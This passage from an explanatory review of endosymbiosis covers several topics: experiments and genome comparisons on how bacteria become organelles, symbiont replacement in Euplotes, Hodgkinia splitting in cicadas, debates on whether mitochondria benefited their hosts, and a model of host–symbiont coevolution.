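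*M. rhizoxinica* spread through the fungus without provoking these walls, and a few of the new spores contained it. The team had given the bacteria a fluorescent protein, so a machine could pick out the glowing spores. They grew only those, collected the next crop of spores and repeated the process. Ten separate lines went through seven rounds. The three best lines, and a mixture of the other seven, then went through three more rounds.

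The association began at a heavy disadvantage. In the first round, only 0.01 per cent of spores carried bacteria, and only 6.3 per cent of those germinated, compared with 63 per cent of spores without bacteria. Giger and colleagues multiplied the share of spores with bacteria by their germination rate to measure how well the partnership reproduced:

| | Round 1 | Round 10, average | Round 10, best line |
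|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spores that carried bacteria and could germinate | 0.0006% | 14.0% | 25.3% |

By the tenth round, spores with bacteria germinated about as often as those without.

The fungus appears to have done most of the adapting. The team found nine common mutations in the fungal lines and none in the bacteria, though their method could have missed large rearrangements of DNA. When they injected the original bacteria into the evolved fungus, 88 per cent of the spores with bacteria germinated, as many as when both partners had evolved, compared with 39 per cent in the original pair. The evolved spores also contained fewer bacteria, and in the original pair the spores with fewer bacteria had germinated better. It is not known how the fungal mutations reduced the number of bacteria.

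When the team stopped sorting the spores, within one round the original partnership fell below the level it needed to continue, while the evolved one lasted four to five rounds. The bacteria still harmed the fungus. Spores that contained them germinated later and aged badly, and after about a month fewer than 5 per cent could germinate. The bacteria did make their toxin in the new host, which might have offset some of this harm in the wild by protecting the fungus from predators. The experiment had no predators, so the fungus benefited from keeping the bacteria only while the machine was selecting spores that contained them.

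Ten rounds of selection improved inheritance of the bacterium, but neither partner came to need the other. The natural partnership is more stable because the fungus cannot make spores without its bacterium, so a fungus that loses it leaves no spores to compete with those of fungi that keep it. In the experiment, spores without bacteria soon took over.

### Which steps recur

No one has watched a bacterium turn into an organelle, so biologists infer the order of steps by comparing living partnerships. Another useful case is *Epithemia*, a group of diatoms (single-celled algae with glassy shells) that contain nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria related to UCYN-A but acquired much later.

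| Endosymbiont or organelle | Estimated age (million years) | Genome size (million base pairs) | Number per host cell | Host proteins found in or on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacterium of *Epithemia* | 12–35 | 2.5–3.1 | 2–16 | 6 |
| Bacterium of *Angomonas* | 40–120 | 0.8 | 1 | at least 7 |
| Nitroplast | about 91 | 1.4–1.5 | 1 | more than 350 |
| Chromatophore | 90–140 | 1.0 | 2 | about 200 detected, more than 400 predicted |

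All four pass from parent to offspring, and their hosts limit their numbers. Since this is true even of the youngest, reliable inheritance probably comes before large-scale protein import. All four have also lost many genes. The free-living relatives of the *Epithemia* endosymbionts have genomes of about 5 million base pairs, so even these endosymbionts have lost around 40 per cent or more of their DNA.

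Elhai (2026), in *Genomes of N2-fixing endosymbionts of unicellular eukaryotes and host-independence*, compared the genomes of six *Epithemia* endosymbionts with those of the nitroplast and the chromatophore. The *Epithemia* endosymbionts still seem to have all the genes they need to copy their DNA and make proteins, while the nitroplast and chromatophore need host proteins for these functions. Some of the *Epithemia* endosymbionts may need little from the host except a source of carbon. We would expect this difference if an endosymbiont first loses genes that its surroundings make unnecessary, and loses essential ones only when the host can supply replacements.

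But the order doesn't depend only on age or genome size. The bacterium in *Angomonas* has the smallest genome of the four, yet Sørensen and colleagues count only seven host proteins in or on it. An endosymbiont can evidently lose many genes and live on small molecules from its host without importing many proteins. *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (2025) goes further and questions whether gene transfer and protein import are necessary for a stable union at all. It describes the endosymbionts of *Epithemia* as permanent compartments of the cell. They may be becoming like the nitroplast, or they may stay as they are, and we can't tell which by comparing living species.

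The three cases differ most in gene transfer. Dozens of genes have moved from the chromatophore to the nucleus in *Paulinella*, one is known to have moved in *Angomonas*, and none has been found in *B. bigelowii*, the alga with the nitroplast. In all three, most of the host proteins that act on the endosymbiont seem to come from sources other than the endosymbiont, usually the host's existing genes. The large gene transfers in the history of mitochondria and plastids therefore look more like a way to extend the host's control than a requirement for gaining it. The routes for importing proteins also differ. *Paulinella* uses a targeting sequence at the start of the protein chain, while *B. bigelowii* uses a different kind at the end.

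A host may also begin to control an endosymbiont before it has lost much of its genome. About 20 million years ago, cereal weevils replaced an ancient bacterial partner with a new one, whose genome is still about 4.5 million base pairs long. Sørensen and colleagues describe how the weevil sends an antimicrobial peptide called ColA into the new bacterium, where it helps regulate the bacterium's growth and keep it in place. Antibodies against ColA also react with the old partner in another weevil, which suggests that weevils were using the peptide long before they acquired the new partner.

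Which partner adapts first may also vary. In the fungus experiment, only the host showed mutations. Giger and colleagues suggest that it could adapt quickly because each fungal cell contains many nuclei, any of which can mutate. They note that in insects the bacterium's genome usually changes faster.

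## What happens to the endosymbionts that do not become organelles?

By the usual count, bacteria have become organelles four times, giving rise to mitochondria, plastids, the chromatophore of *Paulinella* and the nitroplast. Endosymbionts are far more common. *Living together* reports them in nearly every major group of protists, the mostly single-celled eukaryotes that are not animals, plants or fungi. *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (Hoffmann and Cooper, 2024) calls them widespread in insects and other arthropods. Age alone does not turn them into organelles. *Buchnera* has lived in aphids for about 200 million years, roughly twice as long as the nitroplast has lived in its alga, and biologists still class it as an endosymbiont.

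Mitochondria can make success look more common than it was, because nearly all eukaryotes inherited them from a single ancestor.

### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

An organelle can exist only in a host whose ancestors survived the arrival of the bacterium. It is therefore no surprise that no known organelle has wiped out its hosts, since a bacterium that drove its host's lineage to extinction would have left no organelle to study.

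Suppose that 1,000 lineages of single-celled hosts each acquired a bacterium 500 million years ago. Since then, 900 lineages have lost the bacterium, 80 have gone extinct because of it, 19 still have it as an endosymbiont, and in one it has become an organelle. A biologist today would find the 19 endosymbionts and the organelle. The 900 would look like lineages that had never had a bacterium, and the 80 would be missing. If the bacteria had instead driven 800 lineages extinct and only 180 had lost their bacteria, the biologist would find the same 20 cases.

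Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, thinks that when a bacterium invades a new host, one of the two probably dies. Hoffmann and Cooper think that most associations last a single host generation, because the bacterium harms its host too much or disappears by chance. Both views are expectations rather than counts of actual cases. Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman point out in *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* that later evolution has obscured how the surviving partnerships began, so those partnerships can't settle the question either.

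Even for living species, we can't calculate how often endosymbionts become organelles. The number that have done so depends on the definition of an organelle, and some, such as those in *Angomonas* and *Epithemia*, may still be turning into organelles. The number of endosymbionts that could have become organelles is even harder to count. *Living together* notes that most studies of endosymbionts in protists use laboratory cultures, where a host may lose any endosymbiont it can do without. Biologists may also have examined some hosts more closely than others, which could explain why amoebae and ciliates (single-celled organisms covered in tiny hairs) seem especially prone to acquiring endosymbionts.

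### Replacement in *Euplotes*

*Euplotes* is a genus of ciliates that hunt other microbes. The members of one branch, mostly freshwater species, cannot live without bacteria in their cytoplasm, usually of the genus *Polynucleobacter*. *Cellular interactions and evolutionary origins of endosymbiotic relationships with ciliates* reports that one cell can contain up to 1,000 of these bacteria and that neither partner can grow or reproduce without the other. The bacteria are recent arrivals, even though this dependence might suggest a long partnership on its way to producing an organelle. A team led by the biologist Vittorio Boscaro studied the bacteria's genomes and concluded that *Euplotes* repeatedly takes in *Polynucleobacter* from its surroundings and later replaces it with a fresh strain, according to UBC Science's *Hostage situation or harmony* (2017).

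The team then looked for an older partner that *Polynucleobacter* might have displaced. A few populations of *Euplotes* depend on a different bacterium, *Protistobacter* or *Devosia*, and either could have been the original partner. Boscaro, Syberg-Olsen and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Ancient symbiosis, recent symbionts* (2022).

The team first sequenced the genomes of two strains of *Protistobacter* and two of *Devosia*. A bacterium that has lived inside hosts for a very long time, such as *Buchnera*, typically has a tiny genome that contains little except working genes. A recent arrival has a larger genome full of broken genes and repeated stretches of DNA. All four strains looked like recent arrivals, and their genomes had decayed even more than those of the *Polynucleobacter* strains.

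The second test compared the family trees of the bacteria and their hosts. If the hosts had inherited *Protistobacter* from a common ancestor, the two trees should have branched in the same order, but they did not. The team had only two strains of *Devosia*, too few to run the same test. The evidence still suggests that *Euplotes* has needed bacteria for a very long time, although none of the bacterial lineages now inside it is old.

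Bacteria confined to a host tend to accumulate harmful mutations, partly through Muller's ratchet. An aphid has no substitute for *Buchnera* and suffers when its bacteria decay, so selection among aphids removes the worst-damaged strains. *Euplotes* can replace its bacteria with others from its surroundings. Boscaro and colleagues argue that this weakens the selection that would otherwise keep the bacterial genome functional, so each strain decays until another displaces it. The captured strains die out, while their free-living relatives remain common.

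Patrick Keeling, the senior author, told UBC Science that the bacteria are replaced "just like you change your clothes". The genomes show that strains are replaced, but not how. Boscaro and colleagues think new bacteria probably get in by escaping digestion after *Euplotes* eats them. It is unknown whether the host then gets rid of the old strain or the new one outcompetes it.

Researchers also don't know what *Euplotes* needs the bacteria for. It eats a varied diet, so it probably does not need them for missing nutrients, and the team found no unusual abilities that all three kinds of bacteria share. The team suggests that the host gained nothing. Suppose a ciliate carried harmless bacteria and a mutation then destroyed one of its essential chemical pathways. The mutation would have been fatal without the bacteria, but if they could make up for the loss, it would do no harm and could spread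 by chance. Every descendant would then need bacteria of some kind. Boscaro and colleagues therefore conclude that the relationship was never a mutualism (one that benefits both sides), even though neither side can now live without the other.

Some insects also replace their endosymbionts, but most insects studied so far have kept an ancient one. The team predicts that replacement will look more like the norm as biologists sequence more systems.

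### Decay in cicadas

Cicadas feed on xylem sap, the watery fluid that plants draw up from their roots. It contains too few amino acids and vitamins for an insect to live on, and most of the species studied get the rest from two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, which mothers pass to their eggs. In some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages, each with only part of the original genome.

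The process can begin when ordinary mutations cause one *Hodgkinia* cell to lose gene A and another to lose gene B. Both can survive in the same insect, because each uses what the other's gene still produces. If their descendants multiply and the intact cells die out, the cicada needs both lineages to get what one used to provide. Either lineage can then split again. Spencer, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts*, report that the most extreme cases have at least a dozen lineages. Together their genomes exceed 1.5 million base pairs, more than ten times the size of an unsplit genome, but they encode no new functions.

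A cicada now has to pass every essential *Hodgkinia* lineage to every egg, and some lineages are over 100 times rarer than others. In *Tettigades chilensis*, which has six lineages, only 0.8 per cent of the *Hodgkinia* cells carry a particular gene for making vitamin B12. Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues simulated the transfer as a random draw in *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas* (2018). They found that a *T. chilensis* mother would have to put more than 500 *Hodgkinia* cells into each egg to be sure of including at least one of every lineage, and more than 8,000 to include 50 of each.

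The team then estimated the real numbers from microscope images of newly laid eggs:

| Cicada | *Hodgkinia* lineages | *Hodgkinia* cells per egg | Ratio of *Hodgkinia* to *Sulcia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tettigades ulnaria* | 1 | about 4,900 | about 1 to 1 |
| *Tettigades chilensis* | 6 | about 12,000 | 2.4 to 1 |
| *Magicicada septendecim* | at least 12 | about 30,000 | 11.2 to 1 |

The number of *Sulcia* cells did not rise in the same way, so the cicadas seem to have adapted specifically to *Hodgkinia*'s splitting. The adaptation appears to work, since every *Tettigades* egg the team tested contained all the known lineages. In *M. septendecim* the team could track only two versions of one gene, and every egg had both.

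The solution has drawbacks. A larger population of *Hodgkinia* needs more food and space, and it may crowd out *Sulcia*. Campbell and colleagues also speculate that having more bacteria could lead to further splitting, because there would be more chances for mutation and stronger selection among the bacteria inside each insect. The cicada might then have to transmit still more of them.

*Hodgkinia* does not seem to correct the imbalance itself. A lineage with the only copy of a rare gene could make up for its small numbers by reading that gene more often. Spencer and colleagues looked for this by sequencing DNA and RNA from 18 cicadas of six species, but the amount of RNA from each gene mostly followed the gene's copy number. Even unsplit *Hodgkinia* controlled its genes poorly. In one species, almost half of its sequenced RNA came from the wrong strand of the DNA, compared with about 15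 per cent in *Sulcia*.

Several groups of cicadas have replaced *Hodgkinia* with a fungus, and in some other cicadas it has split into separate lineages. *Sulcia* has stayed stable, and every cicada examined so far has kept it. Both bacteria have lived in insects for more than 100 million years, and in cicadas they share the same organ and take the same route into the egg, so the host and its way of passing on bacteria cannot alone explain the difference. *Hodgkinia*'s genes change 50 to 100 times faster than *Sulcia*'s, which Spencer and colleagues think may partly explain why it splits.

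### Dependence that the endosymbiont creates

A host can also come to need a bacterium because the bacterium has changed how the host works. Sullivan describes a laboratory experiment in which a bacterial infection killed most of a population of amoebae, but a few survived with the bacteria still inside them. Their descendants came to depend on the bacteria for an essential enzyme, because the infection had suppressed the amoebae's own production of it. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they got the same result.

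Sullivan calls this addictive symbiosis, a term he takes from the biologist Angela Douglas. The host needs the endosymbiont for something it could previously do alone. His main natural example is *Wolbachia*, which lives only inside the cells of insects, worms and other invertebrates. Some *Wolbachia* provide an ordinary benefit, such as those in bedbugs, which make B vitamins that are scarce in blood. But filarial worms, a group of parasitic roundworms, need *Wolbachia* to develop. When researchers removed it with antibiotics, the worms' embryos failed to establish which end was the front. Embryos of another roundworm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, have the same defect if they lack a gene called *par-1*.

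In the parasitic wasp *Asobara tabida*, removing *Wolbachia* makes females infertile because too many cells die in their ovaries. Animals were organizing their embryos and regulating cell death long before these bacteria arrived, so Sullivan infers that the hosts' ancestors did both without them. Unlike the amoebae, those ancestors can't be tested.

He suggests how such a need might evolve. A host cannot get rid of a bacterium that slightly disrupts one of its proteins. Mutations that make the protein work properly in the bacterium's presence then spread through the host population. The host is now no better off than before the infection, but if it loses the bacterium, the altered protein fails.

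This kind of dependence strengthens the symbiont's position. A wasp that loses its *Wolbachia* leaves no offspring, so selection favours wasps that keep it, even if its only benefit is to restore the fertility they had before they came to depend on it. *Euplotes* depends on its bacteria just as completely, but one strain can replace another, so the dependence protects no particular strain.

Hoffmann and Cooper object to the word "addiction" because hosts do not compulsively seek out bacteria, and because the term implies an evolutionary history that researchers have rarely demonstrated. They would say instead that the host has evolved a dependency. They also object to describing *Wolbachia* as a parasite that manipulates its hosts. Many strains cause cytoplasmic incompatibility, in which embryos die if the father carries *Wolbachia* and the mother does not. Females with the bacterium can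 mate safely with any male. This gives them an advantage once carriers are common, but almost none while carriers are rare, because few females then meet an infected male. Hoffmann and Cooper point out that, in theory, such a strain can become common only if it first helps its hosts in some other way.

An endosymbiont's effect on its host can also change quickly. Within a few decades, one strain of *Wolbachia* in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* went from reducing the number of eggs its hosts laid to increasing it. The effect measured today may therefore be a poor guide to how a partnership began.

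Mutually dependent associations can thus be stable, as with *Buchnera* and *Sulcia*, but they can also decay or have their bacteria repeatedly replaced. The length of an association doesn't show who benefits either. Hoffmann and Cooper note that many *Wolbachia* increase their hosts' fitness even though most of their associations with any one host lineage are brief by evolutionary standards. *Euplotes* has depended on bacteria for far longer, perhaps without ever gaining from it. To find out whether a host is better off, biologists would have to compare it with its ancestors from before the bacterium arrived, not with a modern host that has lost it. They could do that with the amoebae, but the last eukaryotic ancestors without mitochondria died out more than 1.6 billion years ago.

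## Did the captured bacteria, or their hosts, gain from the merger?

To judge whether either partner gained, we would have to know how each lived before they merged. Biologists have three main accounts of how mitochondria began. The host and the bacterium may have lived side by side and fed on each other's products, the host may have eaten the bacterium without digesting it, or the bacterium may have infected the host as a parasite. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, point out that there is no direct evidence for any of these. They also warn against inferring from how mitochondria work now that both partners benefited at first, because partnerships that begin with exploitation can later benefit both sides.

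### Exchange, capture or infection

The exchange account starts from syntrophy, in which two microbes together live on something that neither could break down alone. In its best-known version, the hydrogen hypothesis of 1998, the bacterium gave off hydrogen as waste and the archaeal host lived on it. The best evidence comes from the host's living relatives, the Asgard archaea. Speijer notes that those grown in laboratories so far need other microbes in the culture and have long protrusions that may help them trade chemicals. They have no internal compartments. An archaeon like this might have slowly entangled a bacterial partner without being able to swallow it.

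Any such exchange is open to cheats that take and give nothing back. *Eco-evolutionary modelling of microbial syntrophy indicates the robustness of cross-feeding over cross-facilitation* finds that cooperative pairs eventually win if each partner feeds on waste that would otherwise slow its producer's growth, presumably because a microbe gains nothing by keeping its own waste. If the partners instead secrete enzymes to help each other feed, the arrangement can't resist cheats in the long run.

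The main difficulty is the lack of other examples. *Breath-giving cooperation*, a review published with its referees' comments, originally stated that syntrophy had never led to endosymbiosis. A referee objected that methane-producing microbes live inside ciliates. The revised version says only that, among prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea), syntrophy has never led to an endosymbiosis that the partners can't live without.

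If the host captured the bacterium as food, it needed a way to engulf it. Modern eukaryotes do this by phagocytosis, which uses branched filaments of the protein actin to push the cell membrane around the prey. Kay and colleagues estimate that two proteins needed for the branching arose through gene duplications between 2.9 and 2.06 billion years ago, so the host could have had them when the bacterium arrived about 2.2 billion years ago. The host's digestive compartments seem to have developed around the same time as the merger, and the team could not tell which came first. Capture is more plausible for plastids, since their host was already a eukaryote and may well have eaten bacteria regularly.

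The infection account draws on evidence from other bacteria. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that used family trees to infer how 42 beneficial bacterial symbionts began. The study classed 32 as former parasites, nine as mutualists from the start and one as unclear. The amoebae that came to depend on a lethal infection show that the change from parasite to mutualist can happen within a laboratory experiment.

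For mitochondria, biologists have pointed to the Rickettsiales, a group of alphaproteobacteria that live inside cells and include the agent of typhus. This evidence has weakened. *In the beginning was the word* (Oborník, 2019) acknowledges that a newer analysis puts the ancestor of mitochondria on a deep branch of the alphaproteobacteria. *Bacterial and archaeal symbioses with protists* (Husnik, Tashyreva and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Rickettsiales evolved their adaptations to living in cells inside protists. Protists are eukaryotes, so these adaptations probably reveal little about a bacterium that entered its host before modern eukaryotes existed.

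Capture and infection are also hard to separate. Oborník points out that many parasites enter their hosts by being eaten. The ancestor of plants and algae could have eaten cyanobacteria regularly until one colonised it. In that case, the bacterium took advantage of an encounter that the host began.

Brockhurst and colleagues think endosymbiosis in general is unlikely to start with mutual benefit. Both partners would have to gain, and whatever helped one would also have to help the other, which is improbable for two species that have only just met. Exploitation requires only that one partner gains and can hold on to the other. Inheritance from parent to offspring, and dependence, can align their interests later. Zachar and Boza also lean towards an exploitative start for mitochondria, partly because they know of no endosymbiosis that evolved from mutual syntrophy. But they also report that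 endosymbiosis of any kind is very rare among prokaryotes and that no living archaeon is known to have a prokaryote inside it. If the host was still a simple archaeon, this lack of parallels is a problem for all three accounts.

### Mutual benefit or a power struggle

In 2017 the biologists Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued that people wrongly describe organelles and many other endosymbioses as mutually beneficial. They see these relationships as power struggles, in which the balance of harm and benefit depends on the circumstances. Husnik and colleagues, with Keeling as senior author, develop this view for protists. They point out that biologists almost never measure whether each partner reproduces more with the other than without it. They add that an ecologist may see mutual benefit in a partnership that, over evolutionary time, is "closer to a death-row prison sentence for one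 partner".

The clearest example Husnik and colleagues give is the marine protist *Ornithocercus*, which grows cyanobacteria in a chamber on the outside of its cell and later eats them. The arrangement is stable and the bacteria multiply, but the researchers consider it no more a mutualism than cattle farming. They expect most bacteria that a host has recently captured to decay and die out, as successive strains of *Polynucleobacter* do in *Euplotes*. They contrast these with "professional symbionts" such as the Rickettsiales, which are adapted to life inside cells and often move to new hosts. Professional symbionts drive the association, and the host may gain nothing.

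The argument is harder to apply to mitochondria and plastids, which have not died out. Their dependence on the host doesn't show whether they gained, because a captive can also depend on its captor. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) describes both organelles as generally being in mutualisms that neither side can leave, but it cites Keeling and McCutcheon as saying that the harms and benefits remain uncertain and vary with the point of reference.

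### The algae inside *Paramecium*

A direct test needs partners that can still live apart. Garcia and Gerardo (2014), in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*, observed that biologists routinely compare hosts with and without their symbionts but rarely compare symbionts with and without their hosts. Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, made both comparisons using *Paramecium bursaria*, a freshwater ciliate, and the green alga *Chlorella*, which lives inside it. The algae give the host sugar and oxygen and receive nitrogen compounds in return. They are eukaryotes rather than bacteria, but their situation resembles that of a recently captured cyanobacterium.

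The team grew *Paramecium* with and without algae at several light levels, with either plentiful or scarce bacteria to eat, and measured how fast the populations grew. They also removed algae from their hosts and grew the algae alone under the same light, in a similar liquid. They then compared the density of algae living inside hosts (the average number per host multiplied by the density of hosts) with the density of algae growing alone.

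| Light | Effect of algae on the host's growth | Algae per host | Algae growing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harmful: host populations shrank | Fewer than in dim light | Fewest |
| Dim | No benefit | Most | More |
| Bright | Growth 2.1 times as fast with plentiful food, 5 times with scarce food | Fewest | Most |

The host therefore gained from its algae only in bright light, where the algae lost most by being inside it. Algae growing alone did best in bright light, so Lowe and colleagues concluded that the host, rather than light damage, was probably keeping the numbers down. In bright light each alga makes more sugar, so the host needs fewer of them and can use less nitrogen to feed them.

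Two other findings supported this. Algae inside hosts used light less efficiently than algae growing alone at every light level, a common sign of too little nitrogen. In dim light, some algae escaped and formed small populations beside the hosts, but the team found no escaped algae in bright light, when leaving would have helped the algae most. They found no light level at which both partners gained, and concluded that the host was exploiting the algae. "We found that the symbiont could always do slightly better without the host," Lowe told the science writer Anand Jagatia in *Friends with benefits, or exploitation?* (2016).

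The evidence for control is strong but partly indirect, because the team inferred the nitrogen shortage from photosynthesis and did not measure the flow of nitrogen. A more serious limitation is that the algae growing alone faced no predators or viruses. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that living in a host might protect the algae from such dangers in a pond. Garcia and Gerardo describe an experiment with the glowing bacteria of bobtail squid which shows that leaving out such dangers can hide what microbes gain from living in a host. In filtered seawater, strains that are common in squid survived as well as strains that are rare in squid. In unfiltered seawater the common strains declined, probably because other organisms ate or outcompeted them.

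Whether an alga gains from capture can also depend on how hosts affect free algae. Suppose an alga leaves ten descendants in a pond without *Paramecium*. In a pond with *Paramecium*, a free alga must put so much into avoiding capture that it leaves only four, while a captured alga leaves six. The captured alga does better than its free neighbours but worse than it would if there were no hosts. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues describe a model by Law and Dieckmann in which inheritance of the captive from parent to offspring can evolve under such conditions, after which leaving becomes much harder for the captive. They call the result a mutualism, even though the host creates the danger it protects the captive from.

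Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues report similar patterns in other strains of *P. bursaria* from distant places, and in some strains neither partner can now live alone. Corals also seem to restrain their algae. The algae double about every three days on their own but only every 70 to 100 days inside a coral, and they give the coral about 95 per cent of what they make by photosynthesis. Exploitation can evidently support a lasting partnership. But Lowe and colleagues expect the conflict will often favour partners that can still live alone, which would make a permanent merger less likely.

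### Many descendants, little independence

No one can repeat this experiment with mitochondria, since they can't grow alone, but their numbers are another way to judge whether they gained. Oborník assumes 100 mitochondria in each of the 30 trillion cells of a human body, which makes 3,000 trillion per person. He thinks the true number is higher, because a liver cell can have 2,000. But most human cells are red blood cells, which have none, so the figure is only a rough guide. Plastids have been similarly successful. Eukaryotes carry out an estimated 60 to 80 per cent of the world's conversion of carbon dioxide into living matter, and nearly all of that takes place in the descendants of one captured cyanobacterium.

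Oborník uses these numbers to ask which partner domesticated the other. From the bacterial point of view, he writes, people could be "very sophisticated motile incubators for bacteria". He argues that biologists who describe the host as the active partner have chosen a point of view, and that the bacterial one fits the same facts. He doesn't claim that mitochondria direct what people do.

Garcia and Gerardo explain why numbers can mislead. Ranching has greatly increased the number of cattle, but farmers slaughter most of them before they can breed, so most of the animals leave no descendants. The same is true of mitochondria. Nearly all the mitochondria in a human body die with it, and generally only the ones in a woman's eggs can have descendants in the next generation. But the lineage has lasted for about two billion years and spread to almost every habitat on Earth, which is a reproductive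 success by any ordinary standard.

That success did not keep the bacterium independent. Mitochondria depend on their hosts for most of their proteins, and the shrunken ones in *Giardia* still multiply but have no genes of their own. Oborník would classify other organelles as bacteria, but he thinks those without a genome have lost the last trace of their autonomy.

Mitochondria and plastids have multiplied enormously but lost almost all their autonomy. Some of the bacteria's genes also did well by moving to the nucleus, where the host copies them with its own chromosomes. Whether the bacteria gained therefore depends on whether we count organelles, surviving genes or the ability to live without a host.

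### Did mitochondria make complex cells affordable?

Mitochondria supply most of the energy in almost all eukaryotic cells, but a modern host's need for them doesn't show that its ancestors were worse off without them. The biochemists Nick Lane and William Martin proposed in 2010 that the host's gain was enormous and that complex cells could not have evolved without it.

Lane and Martin's argument starts from the fact that bacteria make ATP in the membrane around the cell. If a round cell doubles in width, its surface grows fourfold but its volume grows eightfold, so a larger bacterium has less of this membrane for each unit of volume. Mitochondria put this membrane inside the cell, where the host can add more of it. Because each mitochondrion keeps only a few genes, the cell can do this without copying a full bacterial genome every time. According to *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic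 barrier to genome complexity*, Lane and Martin supported the idea by comparing the power per gene in 12 eukaryotes and 55 prokaryotes. *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin* concludes that mitochondria supplied the energy that the new features of eukaryotes required.

In *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2017), Lynch and Marinov calculated the energy budgets of many kinds of cell and concluded that eukaryotes use energy no more efficiently than prokaryotes. They accept that mitochondria were important in the history of life, but see no reason to think that the energy from them made cells complex.

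Whether eukaryotes have more energy available than bacteria depends largely on whether it is measured per gene or per unit of volume. A eukaryotic cell with 1,000 times the volume and power of a bacterium and five times as many genes would have 200 times as much power per gene but the same power per unit of volume. If the energy needed to use more genes is what limits complexity, the cell appears to have energy to spare, but if most of its energy goes on building and running a larger cell, it has none left over.

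*Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (Gerlitz and colleagues, 2018) checked 80 of the 246 published values that Lynch and Marinov had used and found that more than half of the 80 either differed from the cited source or did not appear there. It did not try to show that the overall trend was wrong. In *Response to Martin and colleagues* (2018), Lynch and Marinov replied that they had already dealt with the problem and that their conclusions had not changed.

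Defenders of the energy hypothesis have also argued that these calculations omit the largest use of energy, which is developing new proteins. *Endosymbiotic selective pressure at the origin of eukaryotic cell biology* compares a new protein to a vaccine, which costs far more to develop than to manufacture. Most mutations are useless or harmful, so a lineage that invents thousands of proteins must first make many failed versions. This is a reasonable objection to calculations based on finished cells, but the energy spent on past failures is much harder to calculate, so the argument is harder to test.

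The two sides still disagreed in 2026. Lynch had suggested that *Escherichia coli* kept growing in a bioreactor should have excess energy and become substantially more complex within a few years. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* replies that growing cells have no excess, because they need their roughly 10 billion ATP molecules per division to grow. It adds that no one has seen *E. coli* turn into anything like yeast in 75,000 generations.

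The order of events provides evidence that doesn't depend on the energy calculations. If the host was already complex when the bacterium arrived, mitochondria can't have supplied the energy for that complexity to evolve. Kay and colleagues dated duplications in 135 gene families and found that 85 per cent of those in genes of archaeal origin came before the merger. They infer that the host already had an elaborate internal skeleton, membranes for moving materials around the cell and at least the beginnings of a nucleus. They therefore reject the hydrogen hypothesis and other accounts in which the merger came first, although a complex host could still have exchanged food with the bacterium.

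These results count heavily against the strongest form of Lane and Martin's claim, but they are compatible with a weaker one. Kay and colleagues do not claim that the early host was as large or as complex as a modern eukaryote, so mitochondria could still have supplied the energy for later growth. Their method also had to exclude genes that first appeared in eukaryotes, including those for many parts of the nucleus. A gene's duplication gives only the earliest date at which its new function could have evolved.

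Speijer thinks that oxygen damage may have made the host's gene duplications look older than they are, and also asks what happened to the complex hosts that never acquired a bacterium. On Kay and colleagues' timeline such cells existed for hundreds of millions of years, yet every known eukaryote has mitochondria or descends from ancestors that had them. Biologists used to explain this by arguing that cells with mitochondria were so much more efficient that they outcompeted the rest. That would imply a large gain for the host, but it fits poorly with the view that the extra energy mattered little. The other lineages may also have died out for unrelated reasons. Speijer suggests looking for a surviving archaeon that has a nucleus and can engulf its prey, which would show that a cell can become complex without mitochondria.

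## When does natural selection favour the host over the endosymbiont?

The experiment on *Paramecium* and its algae showed which partner gains now, but not which would gain after the two had evolved together for thousands of generations. Mathematical models can address that question if their assumptions are realistic. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) models a host and an endosymbiont that already can't live apart. In the model, which partner ends up exploiting the other depends largely on how many hosts there are, how many endosymbionts live in each, and how often endosymbionts move between hosts.

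### Selection at two levels

In the model, the host's genome and the endosymbiont's genome each control one trait. The endosymbiont's trait, *s*, is how much it gives to the host (positive values) or takes from it (negative values). Each step up helps the host at the endosymbiont's expense, and each step down does the reverse. The host's trait, *h*, is how much it extracts from the endosymbiont. Many sites in the DNA contribute to each trait, and a mutation at one site moves the trait by one step.

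The traits determine each partner's fitness, which is how well it reproduces compared with a partnership where both traits are zero:

host fitness = e^(α*s* + δ*h*)

endosymbiont fitness = e^−(β*s* + ε*h*)

If α is 0.001, a host whose endosymbionts are one step more cooperative has about 0.1 per cent more offspring. The coefficient δ is the host's gain from one step in its own trait, and ε is what that step costs the endosymbiont. The value of ε doesn't affect the outcome, because endosymbionts compete only with others in the same host, and the host treats them all alike. That leaves five quantities that decide how the endosymbiont evolves:

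| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of hosts in the population |
| K | Number of endosymbionts in each host |
| m | Chance that a host receives one endosymbiont from elsewhere in a generation |
| α | Benefit to the host of one cooperative step by the endosymbiont |
| β | Cost of that step to the endosymbiont |

A mutation first appears in one endosymbiont, whose descendants then either take over the host or die out. Both selection and chance (genetic drift) affect the outcome. Suppose a host contains K = 1,000 endosymbionts and β is 0.001. A mutation with no effect would take over one time in 1,000. By the model's formula, a selfish mutation takes over about 2.3 times in 1,000 and a cooperative one about 0.3 times, so selfish mutations succeed roughly seven times as often. In a host with ten endosymbionts, the difference shrinks to about 2 per cent, because chance then matters far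 more than such a small advantage.

Selection among hosts instead favours cooperative endosymbionts, because hosts that carry them have more offspring. This advantage also has more effect in a large population than in a small one. In the long run, endosymbionts become selfish or cooperative depending on which of the two kinds of selection overcomes chance more effectively.

### The threshold

If endosymbionts never move between hosts, the strength of selection relative to chance is βK inside each host and αN among hosts, so the two balance when αN = βK.

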